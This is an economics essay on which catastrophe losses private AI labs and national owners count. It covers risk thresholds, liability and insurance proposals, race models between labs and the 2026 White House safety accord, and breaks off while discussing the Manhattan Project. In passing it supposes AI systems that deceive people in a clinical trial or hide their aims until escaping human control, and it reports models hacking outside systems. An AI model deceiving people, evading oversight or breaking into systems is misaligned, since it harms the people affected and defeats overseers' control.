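# Which harms a national owner internalizes when developing frontier AI

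## Whose losses an owner counts when it takes a risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build most of them, and several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Many researchers, and the heads of some of these companies, warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use one to design a lethal virus, or a system that its makers could no longer stop might act on goals they did not intend.

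Writers set different thresholds for a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, and reserves the word "existential" for events from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including extinction. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

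Most of those people would have had no say in the project that killed them. Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than the one who decides on the activity that causes it. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river and leaves the towns downstream to pay for the damage. An owner internalizes a harm when it bears the harm, or gives it weight, so that the harm changes its decision. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, along with misinformation, bias, loss of privacy and cheaper cyberattacks, and concludes that AI firms make large private gains without internalizing the full costs to everyone else.

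One proposed remedy is to change the owner. A private owner is a firm and its shareholders, who decide on development and keep the profit. A national owner is a state that owns a frontier AI project or has the final say over it. A state can become a national owner through nationalization, which transfers a private firm or its assets into state ownership. Soft nationalization goes part of the way, leaving the firms private while the state gains increasing control over them through contracts, reviews, access rules and orders. Other owners are also possible. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a project run by a coalition of countries with an American government project, regulated private firms and a project led by the United Nations.

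The economic case for a national owner is that it has reason to count more of the harm from a catastrophe than a firm does. A firm can lose no more than it has, so it ignores most of the harm. A state has reason to count the deaths of its own citizens, which are a far larger loss than any firm could suffer. But it does not have the same reason to count the deaths of foreigners.

Economists widely accept that firms count only part of the losses they risk causing. How much of those losses states count is less settled. Charles Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by asking how to get AI labs to internalize the risk of extinction, and raises the possibility of a tax on the chips that AI runs on. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, applies the same reasoning to states and firms in his lecture *The economics of human extinction*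 (Australian Treasury, 2026), saying that both capture much of the upside of a frontier technology and "bear only a fraction of the downside". The fraction is larger for a state. Whether it is large enough to correct the risk-taking, or whether state ownership would mainly shift the risk to other people, depends on who receives the gains and who bears the losses.

### The decision rule

Suppose an owner can go ahead with a project or leave it alone. If it goes ahead, there is a probability p of catastrophe, in which case the owner counts a loss L. Otherwise all goes well and the owner gains B. Leaving the project alone brings neither gain nor loss. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and that sum is positive when

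p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the owner's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still prefers to go ahead. L is the loss the owner counts, which may be a small part of the total loss. Two owners with the same technology and the same estimate of p can therefore both calculate correctly and reach opposite decisions.

Start with a firm that stands to gain $1 trillion and has $1 trillion to lose. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. It would be 50% whether the catastrophe killed everyone on Earth or a million people, so long as it ruined the firm. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof: it cannot pay for the harm it causes, so liability beyond its assets does not deter it. (The people who run the firm would die too, of course. If ten thousand managers and staff weighed their own lives at the official value used below, that would add $118 billion to L and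 bring the threshold down to about 47%.)

For a state, L has to include lives. Governments already put a monetary value on preventing one expected death, called the value of a statistical life. If people will pay $1,180 each, on average, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, then ten thousand of them will together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate what people will pay to avoid such small risks by asking them, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report that $11.8 million was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

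Suppose instead that the United States owns the project and that success would be worth $100 trillion to it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 330 million Americans, a loss of about $3,900 trillion when valuing each life at $11.8 million. The threshold falls from the firm's 50% to about 2.5%. At that threshold, each American would receive about $303,000 in exchange for a 1-in-40 chance of death.

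The same catastrophe would also kill nearly 8 billion foreigners, whom this owner has left out. In cost-benefit analysis, people whose gains and losses are not counted are said to lack standing. Official rules on the standing of foreigners vary, even within one government. If the owner gives all 8.2 billion people standing, at the same value per life, the loss grows to about $97,000 trillion. If the gain is still $100 trillion and goes only to Americans, the threshold is about 0.1%.

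But if everyone in the world gained as much from the project as each American does, the total gain would be about $2,500 trillion. The threshold would then return to 2.5%, the same as when the American government counted only Americans.

| Who decides, and for whom | Gain counted | Loss counted | Risk threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A firm, for its shareholders | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 50% |
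| A state, for its own citizens | $100 trillion | about $3,900 trillion | about 2.5% |
| An owner that counts everyone, gains in one country | $100 trillion | about $97,000 trillion | about 0.1% |
| An owner that counts everyone, equal gains for all | about $2,500 trillion | about $97,000 trillion | about 2.5% |

The two 2.5% figures match because, when each person gets the same gain and runs the same risk, the number of people multiplies both B and L and cancels. A state that cares only about its own citizens then makes the same choice as a perfectly impartial owner, because its citizens are representative of everyone affected.

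### How far the numbers can be trusted

The $100 trillion gain is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. The state's threshold is about 0.3% with a gain of $10 trillion and about 20% with a gain of $1,000 trillion. The threshold is much less sensitive to the value per life, falling only from about 4% to about 2% between the bottom and top of the Department of Transportation's range.

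This matters because expert estimates of the risk fall in the range where the firm and the state would decide differently. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture cites a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment were 5% or 10%, depending on which of three wordings the question used. The question concerned AI in general rather than any one project, so the comparison is loose. Still, if each took 5% as its p, the firm in the example would go ahead, while the state would stop unless it expected success to be worth more than about $205 trillion.

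Jones has used a scenario in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year. If American output starts at about $28 trillion and would otherwise grow at 2% a year, the cumulative extra output passes $100 trillion in the eighth year and $205 trillion in the eleventh, before discounting. A government that expected such growth could count all its citizens' lives at full value and still accept a 5% chance of killing them all.

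Dollars may be the wrong unit for such a gain, though. The best evidence on this is Jones's own *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in return for 10% growth. The answer depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, the limit is about one in three. If the value of extra consumption falls off more steeply, in a way that many economists find realistic, the limit drops to 2% or less, because people who already live well gain more from extra years of life than from extra consumption. Even with this steeper decline, the limit rises to about 25% if AI also cures enough disease to halve death rates.

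These figures all describe a representative person who both receives the gains and bears the risk, so they involve no externality. An owner that internalized every harm to every human being could therefore still defend a threshold of 2% or of 33%. Changing the owner settles whose losses count but not how much risk those people would want to run, and the disagreement over how much risk to run is about as large as the one over whose losses count.

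In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate what a planner who cares about everyone would give up to remove the risk. Under the same mild assumption that gave Jones a cutoff of one in three, the planner would forgo at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. Under steeper assumptions, the planner would either give up almost all consumption or prefer not to build the technology.

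Economists developed the value of a statistical life for small risks, like the 1-in-10,000 chance in the example, so it is less reliable for a risk as large as a 1-in-40 chance of everyone dying. The total of $3,900 trillion is about 140 years of American output. Nobody could pay that much, so the figure is useful only for weighing the risk in a decision.

The weight given to each life is itself the subject of an old dispute. The American judge Richard Posner argues that as a risk becomes very small, the sum people want for bearing it falls faster than the risk does, until they might ask for nothing at all. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on how a court should treat a claim that an experiment might destroy the Earth, rejects this adjustment on the ground that a life is worth the same however likely its loss. It multiplies $5 million per life by a world population of six billion,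 for a total of $30,000 trillion. Posner's discount could decide whether an owner takes a one-in-a-billion risk, but it has little bearing at the percentages in expert surveys of AI risk.

The article then adds people not yet born, over the Earth's remaining lifetime, at $129,000 for each year of life. The thresholds above leave those people out, and so do both kinds of owner. As Leigh pointed out in the Australian Treasury lecture, future people cannot vote, sue or buy insurance. Anyone who gives them much weight will think 2.5% far too high, and will see state ownership as correcting only for harm to compatriots who are alive now.

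### When ignoring foreigners changes the decision

The last row of the table shows why a national owner does not necessarily take too much risk, even though it leaves out 96% of the world's people. Ignoring foreigners distorts the decision when the gains stay at home, when the harm falls only abroad, or when the state counts a rival's success as a loss.

Suppose the owner's citizens receive a share g of the project's gains, B, and bear a share h of the losses, L. An owner that counts everyone goes ahead if the odds of catastrophe, p/(1 − p), are below B/L. A national owner goes ahead if those odds are below gB/hL, so it accepts odds g/h times as high. If its citizens receive 4% of the gains and bear 4% of the losses, g/h is 1 and the two owners accept the same odds. If they receive all the gains and bear 4% of the losses, g/h is about 25, which accounts for the difference between 0.1% and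 2.5% in the table.

The ratio can also fall below 1, as it does for a state whose citizens would share in a catastrophe but see little of the profit. Such a state would be more cautious than an impartial owner. Most countries without their own frontier AI project are probably in this position, but they do not decide whether to take the risk.

Gains can stay at home without any malice towards foreigners if the prize is winner-takes-all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers, a leader and a follower, who would each suffer a ruinous loss D if a deployment went wrong. The leader weighs the prize against its own D, while a social planner who cares about both developers weighs the same prize against 2D. If the prize equals D and the cost of investment is ignored, the leader accepts a risk of up to one half, but the planner accepts only up to one third.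 The leader therefore deploys too early even though it fully counts its own expected loss. The paper concludes that voluntary safety measures alone cannot close the gap. The result does not depend on the developers being firms. If they were two states, each would count its own deaths in full but ignore the other's.

Harm that falls only abroad is the extreme case, since h is then zero and the threshold is 100%. Imagine a project worth $100 trillion to its owner that could go wrong and kill ten million people, all of them foreign. At $11.8 million per life, the loss is $118 trillion, and an impartial owner would go ahead only if the risk were below about 46%. A state that gave those people no weight would go ahead even if the disaster were nearly certain. A catastrophe that kills everyone cannot fall only abroad, but smaller disasters can. For example, a military system could do its damage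 far from home, where it is tested or used, or a cyberweapon could escape into other countries' hospitals. The more a national owner turns its project to military use, the more of the possible harm it shifts onto people whose losses it does not count.

A rival's possible success changes the value of leaving the project alone, which the rule above set at zero. If a state believes that holding back means a hostile government will build the system, and regards that outcome as a disaster in its own right, then the value of holding back falls below zero and the threshold rises. This extra reason to hurry, which comes from winning a prize a rival would otherwise win, is called the contest effect. It adds to the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk added by one developer's speed that falls on the other developers. RAND, the American research organization, modeled the choice of whether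 to accelerate AGI development as a trade-off between a first-mover advantage and dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. Its model suggests that incentives will continue to favor acceleration. Firms also have rivals, but a firm that loses a race loses money, whereas a government may fear for its country's independence. On this one point, a national owner could therefore be more reckless than a firm.

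### A reason to count, and the money not spent

The analysis so far has treated the state as an idealized owner that counts 330 million lives when it weighs a risk, because it has reason to. Safety spending is one way to check whether real governments do this. The sums are public, and a government that cared only about its own citizens would still have a reason to spend.

Shulman and Thornley set out that case using the American government's methods. They take published estimates of the risk of catastrophe over the next century (10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, 5% from nuclear war) and get a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then propose prototype vaccines and better protective equipment,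 a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The whole package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, of which AI accounts for at most $10 billion.

Shulman and Thornley assume that the package cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Such a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount at 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance, and suppose that the government pays everything up front and gets the whole benefit at the end of the ten years. The discounted benefit is at least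 $646 billion, against a cost of $400 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth roughly $517 billion to them alone. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. They defend it as a low bar, since it requires only that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the ways the decade might go. On their conservative figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so their conclusion would hold if the true reduction were a third smaller than assumed, but not if it were ten times smaller. Jones reaches the same conclusion by a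 different method. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk alone, around $280 billion for the United States, was worthwhile in 65% of Jones's simulations, with no weight on future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was small or money could do little to reduce it.

Foreigners do matter to how much a state should spend. Survival is a global public good: the country that pays for prevention bears the entire cost, while the whole world benefits, so every government is tempted to let others pay. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points fails their conservative test for the United States alone, but would pass for a group of countries that split the cost. If foreign lives counted at the American value, the $646 billion would become about $16 trillion.

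But the $400 billion package passes without any of that, and the United States does not fund it. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, much of it unsuited to the worst threats, and spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. The government has strong selfish reasons to count these deaths, yet it has mostly not counted them. This is a problem for the argument about ownership, because the 2.5% threshold depends on the assumption that a state will count a harm if it has a reason to.

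Governments do sometimes accept large economic losses to protect lives. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although much of that loss came from individuals who stayed at home voluntarily. Those deaths were visible and had already begun, but decision-makers have little to gain from preventing a danger that has not yet killed anyone. Shulman and Thornley observe that many people would benefit from a safer world, but working for one is in almost nobody's interest, because whoever does the work bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Voters hardly know about the risks and do not reward politicians for reducing them. Leigh, who holds elected office, made a similar point in the Australian Treasury lecture, saying that a government's tighter oversight of AI succeeds when nothing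 dramatic happens, which makes the success hard to show.

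## Three private labs in a race

A frontier lab has a lot to lose. Zachary Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing set out a path to more than $2 trillion. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

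Those valuations already include most of what a lab would lose in a catastrophe. A lab's shares are worth so much partly because of its reputation, so adding the loss of customers' trust to a trillion-dollar bankruptcy would count the same loss twice. Lawsuits can take the firm's assets, but limited liability protects its shareholders' other property. The lives of owners and staff add only a little to the total, as the earlier example showed.

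Even if OpenAI could turn its whole $1.4 trillion valuation into cash, it could pay full compensation for only about 119,000 deaths, at $11.8 million per life. In practice it could pay for far fewer, because the valuation depends on future profits that such a disaster would probably destroy.

### Where liability stops working

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, identifies two gaps in the deterrent. The first is that ordinary negligence law requires victims to prove that a developer skipped an established precaution that would have prevented the harm. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a lab that ran all the standard tests would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. Weil would close this gap with strict liability,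 which already makes people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were.

The other gap comes from the size of the harm, and strict liability doesn't close it. In Weil's example, an AI system kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the system kills one million people or ten million.

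Suppose a firm worth $1.4 trillion could spend $10 billion to cut the chance of a million deaths from 1% to 0.5%. The deaths would be a loss of $11.8 trillion, so the precaution is worth $59 billion to society. It is worth only $7 billion to the firm, which can lose no more than its own value, so the firm would not spend the $10 billion. Reducing the toll from a million deaths to 200,000 would be worth nothing to the firm, because either disaster would ruin it.

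Compulsory insurance helps with harms that an insurer can afford, because an insurer that has to pay for a disaster will want to inspect the lab and charge more for a riskier system. For larger harms, the insurer is judgment-proof too.

Weil proposes making firms pay for near misses. For example, a drug company might use an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system might manipulate people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it shows that the system will deceive people in ways neither its maker nor its user intended. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the far larger disaster such a system might have caused.

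Whether this is enough depends on how many near misses come before each catastrophe. With 1,000 of them, as Weil notes, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with only 10, the damages probably won't deter the worst risks. If the largest insurable sum were $100 billion, damages from 1,000 near misses would cover $100 trillion, the loss from about 8.5 million deaths. Covering the $97,000 trillion loss from the death of everyone on Earth would take almost a million near misses. A system that hid its aims until it could escape human control might cause no near misses before the catastrophe.

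Cristian Trout (2024) raises further objections to punitive damages in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Such damages would require a major change in American tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would have to guess how closely each small harm was related to a catastrophe, and firms might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

Trout would instead have the government insure the risk and charge every developer above a certain level of computing power a fee before each training run. The fee would be based on the estimated chance of various disasters, taken from a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. The survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted, so that each respondent does best by answering honestly if most others do. Because developers would want to understate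 the risk, Trout suggests ignoring each firm's own answers when setting its fee and having independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

The pricing method matters. The American government has also indemnified nuclear power operators, but it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum output by a fixed number. Trout points out that this gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen the size of the plant.

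A fee based on the full expected loss would be $118 billion for a 1% chance of killing a million people. For a chance of about 1 in 2,800 of killing every American, it would be $1.4 trillion, the whole value of OpenAI. A fee above that level would in effect be a ban rather than insurance, though a ban may be the right answer.

Trout concedes in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is existential. A government that undercharges for flood insurance eventually has to pay for its mistake, but it would never have to pay for undercharging for extinction risk. It therefore has no more financial incentive than a firm to set the fee correctly. Its only reason to do so is that it cares about its citizens' lives, and a government that owns the lab has the same reason to account for the risk.

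State ownership might even weaken the incentive to prevent smaller disasters, the kind that liability can still deter. Weil notes that sovereign immunity generally shields governments from lawsuits, and that officials usually respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

### Gan's model of the race

Lawsuits provide no remedy for the harm a lab causes by making its rivals hurry. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes information about its system and so helps others catch up. If the leading labs respond by rushing out something dangerous, the victims could not plausibly sue the company that published the information.

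In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs crossing what Gan calls the takeoff period. This period begins with a system that can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

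A higher research share means earlier arrival and more danger. The danger grows with a model's capability and with how fast that capability rises, but shrinks as safety researchers learn more. A lab that slows down reaches each dangerous level with more safety knowledge, but also spends more months there. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge matters more than the extra time, so slowing down reduces the total risk.

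Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already. Summing this rate over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75%.

Each lab tries to maximize

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe. H is the average of the three labs' own hazards, so each lab controls only a third of it. The second factor discounts a late arrival, where T is the arrival date in months and r is the monthly discount rate. The last factor is the lab's stake. The lab gets B if the world survives, plus a commercial prize Π if it wins the contest, which happens with probability p. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes.

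Arriving first improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much an early arrival counts. With Gan's value of 0.075 for κ, a lab that arrives a year before both its rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main scenario |
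| --- | --- | --- |
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate | 0.25% a month |
| Π | Prize | 3 times B |
| π | Prize as a share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| κ | Effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning | 0.075 |
| V | Cut in cumulative hazard if every lab takes one more month | 8.3% a month at racing speed |

A V of 8.3% means that the month lowers H by 0.083. It does not lower the probability of catastrophe by 8.3 percentage points.

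If one lab arrives a month later while the other two keep racing, it loses 0.25% of its stake to discounting. Its chance of the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers the value of its stake by another 2.5%. But the chance that everyone survives rises from 25% to about 25.7%, which makes its stake worth 2.75% more. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the lab has no reason to slow down.

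The other two labs would also have benefited from the extra safety, but the first lab did not count their benefit. If all three had delayed together, none would have fallen behind. Each would have lost only the 0.25%, in return for a cut in hazard three times as large.

In symbols, the lab counts a benefit of V/N from the month and a cost of r + κ(N−1)π/N. Setting the two equal and multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for a race in balance:

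V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side comes to about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality adds 0.50 because each lab ignores the danger to the other two, and the contest effect adds the remaining 7.5. Racing labs therefore refuse any month of delay that cuts the hazard by less than about 8.3%. A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab leaves only the discounting term, so the labs would accept a month of delay that cut the hazard by as little as 0.25%.

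| Case | Hazard cut required for a month's delay | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
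| Three labs, no contest effect | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months each lab has about 2,900 times what it started with. Even a research share of 0.06% then gives it more computing power for research than its entire original stock. If the common rule could delay arrival by only 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%.

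### What the scenario assumes

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth to OpenAI. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and picks the κ that makes them do so. The 7.5 for the contest effect is therefore a residual, the amount that must be added to discounting and the hazard externality to explain a race as fast as the assumed one.

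The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on which of the two distortions one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two distortions multiply each other. Ignoring the other labs' losses triples the weight of both the prize and discounting, so the 8.3 is three times the sum of 0.25 and 2.5.

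Gan also works through a milder scenario, in which racing at full speed carries a 25% risk and a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. A month of delay is then worth 1.7% at racing speed, about seven times what the common rule requires. The contest explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality explains the larger part in this scenario.

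The fitting procedure fails below a risk of about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality would by themselves make labs race faster than Gan assumes. The median estimates in the survey of AI researchers, 5% and 10%, are both below that level. Those estimates don't refer to a race at full speed, so they may not be the right input, but using them would mean putting less weight on the contest than in Gan's main scenario.

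The model also assumes that labs cannot change their research share along the way or choose how much to spend on safety, and that their revenue from customers has no effect on the decision. Gan acknowledges that letting labs change speed in response to rivals could alter the result.

### One owner instead of three

Gan assumes at least two labs, but we can also set N to 1 in the condition. The contest term then disappears because N − 1 is zero, and the hazard externality disappears because there are no other labs to harm. This leaves V = r, exactly the condition for a common rule.

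This step of the argument does not depend on who the single owner is. A private monopoly formed by merging the three labs would slow down just as much as a state company that cared only about profit. The size of the owner's stake doesn't matter either, because the probability of survival multiplies the whole stake. Any merger would end the race between the domestic labs, and so would an enforced rule that left all three in private hands, although arguments for nationalization often credit the state with ending it. Foreign labs would still be racing, whoever owned the merged one. In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding in full and immediately would also end the domestic race, because no lab could get ahead, but foreign rivals could read the findings too.

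What a public owner might add is concern for the people outside the labs. Gan's common rule leaves them out, since it maximizes only the combined value of the labs. To include them, let the single owner gain S from success, valued at today's prices, and count a further loss L if there is a catastrophe. Ignoring exactly when that loss falls, the condition becomes

V = r × S/(S + L)

The fraction on the right is the risk threshold from the basic decision rule. For a merged firm that counts only its future profits, L is zero, so the fraction is 1, compared with 2.5% for the state in the earlier example. That state would accept another month of delay for one fortieth of the safety benefit the merged firm would require.

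In Gan's main scenario, ending the race cuts the risk from 75% to 6%, and any single owner has reason to end it. Concern for outsiders could remove at most the remaining 6 points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, 6% is well below the firm's 50% threshold but more than twice the state's 2.5% threshold, so the merged firm would go ahead at its preferred pace and the state would not.

Gan discounts at 3% a year, but investors in a risky technology company usually want a much higher return. At 12% a year, the merged firm would require a hazard cut of 1% a month, four times as much as in the table, so a patient public owner might make a difference of more than 6 points. But Gan's common rule also ignores what people outside the labs could gain from AI. A government that counted new medicines and cheaper services would have reasons to hurry that a monopolist lacks.

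A state that bought only one of the three labs would achieve much less. In Gan's calculation, if one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

### Slowing down without a merger

In Gan's model, a voluntary agreement to slow down would collapse because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by letting firms respond to each other. Each of their two firms can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to a maximum of 1, and can see the other's progress. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster that would end both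 firms' profits becomes possible, and widening the gap between that firm and safety either raises the probability of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of a race in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level with safety cannot keep pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does.
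- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off if both paced. But if the leader expects its rival to race regardless, it earns about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival catches up than by racing at once. So it races, and its rival does too, for the same reason. Each firm races because it expects the other to, so a credible promise to respond in kind could allow both to pace. Gan's model rules out such a promise because each lab picks its speed once and for all.

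The problem is harder to solve when risk is low. Below the lower cutoff, each firm earns more by racing than by pacing, even if its rival paces. If the firms discount the future heavily enough, their combined profit is also highest when both race. A merger would then change nothing, because the merged firm would race too, and only people outside the firms would have a reason to object.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They say that if firms internalized any of the losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer cases in which both firms always race. This is the best support in either model for an owner that counts its citizens' losses. It supports liability and risk-based fees just as well, since those also make a firm bear losses it would otherwise ignore.

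Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that external evaluators in the labs could help by revealing progress early.

### What the labs did in 2026

Fudenberg and Koh wrote in September 2026, when the idea of pacing frontier development had just become respectable in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for labs to do so, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

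Under the Accord's terms, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a board committee oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but Gan notes that the Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. On the same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

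Gan's model suggests that audits would reduce the risk much less on their own than with a common rule on speed. Suppose audits led every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. Because the work would be safer, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4%. This calculation treats an audit only as an increase in the computing power devoted to safety, and Gan does not assess how well the audits would work. Audits might also make pacing easier, as Fudenberg and Koh describe, if auditors told rival labs how far each one had got. But the Accord does not require the companies to publish the audit results.

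According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed forming a joint organization to set industry standards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea. A standard limiting the speed of development would have to bind Meta too, because a lab outside it could pull ahead while the others held back.

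OpenAI's own record at the time was mixed. Basu reported that Altman said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But delaying a listing does not slow research, and OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

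A lab that slowed down alone would pay for safety that also benefited its rivals. In Gan's main scenario, arriving six weeks late would cost the lab about 4% of its stake through discounting and a smaller chance of the prize, or about $80 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. The lower risk of catastrophe would be worth about as much to the lab, so it would roughly break even. Its two rivals would get the same reduction in risk and a better chance of the prize at no cost.

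## The American nuclear weapons programme and its victims at home and abroad

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI mean the wartime programme in which the American government built the first atomic bombs. That programme had most of what a merger of the AI labs would bring, because a single owner controlled the work, no domestic rival could overtake it, and it had no shareholders. It did have a foreign rival, and its managers still had to decide whose deaths to worry about. That decision came up first over a risk to everyone on Earth, then over where to explode the bombs, and finally over what to pay the people who fell ill.

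### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski, Robert Serber and four others. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would heat light atoms until they fused and released far more energy. He raised the possibility that a bomb able to fuse hydrogen might also fuse the nitrogen in the air, and that each burning region might ignite the next until the whole atmosphere had burned.

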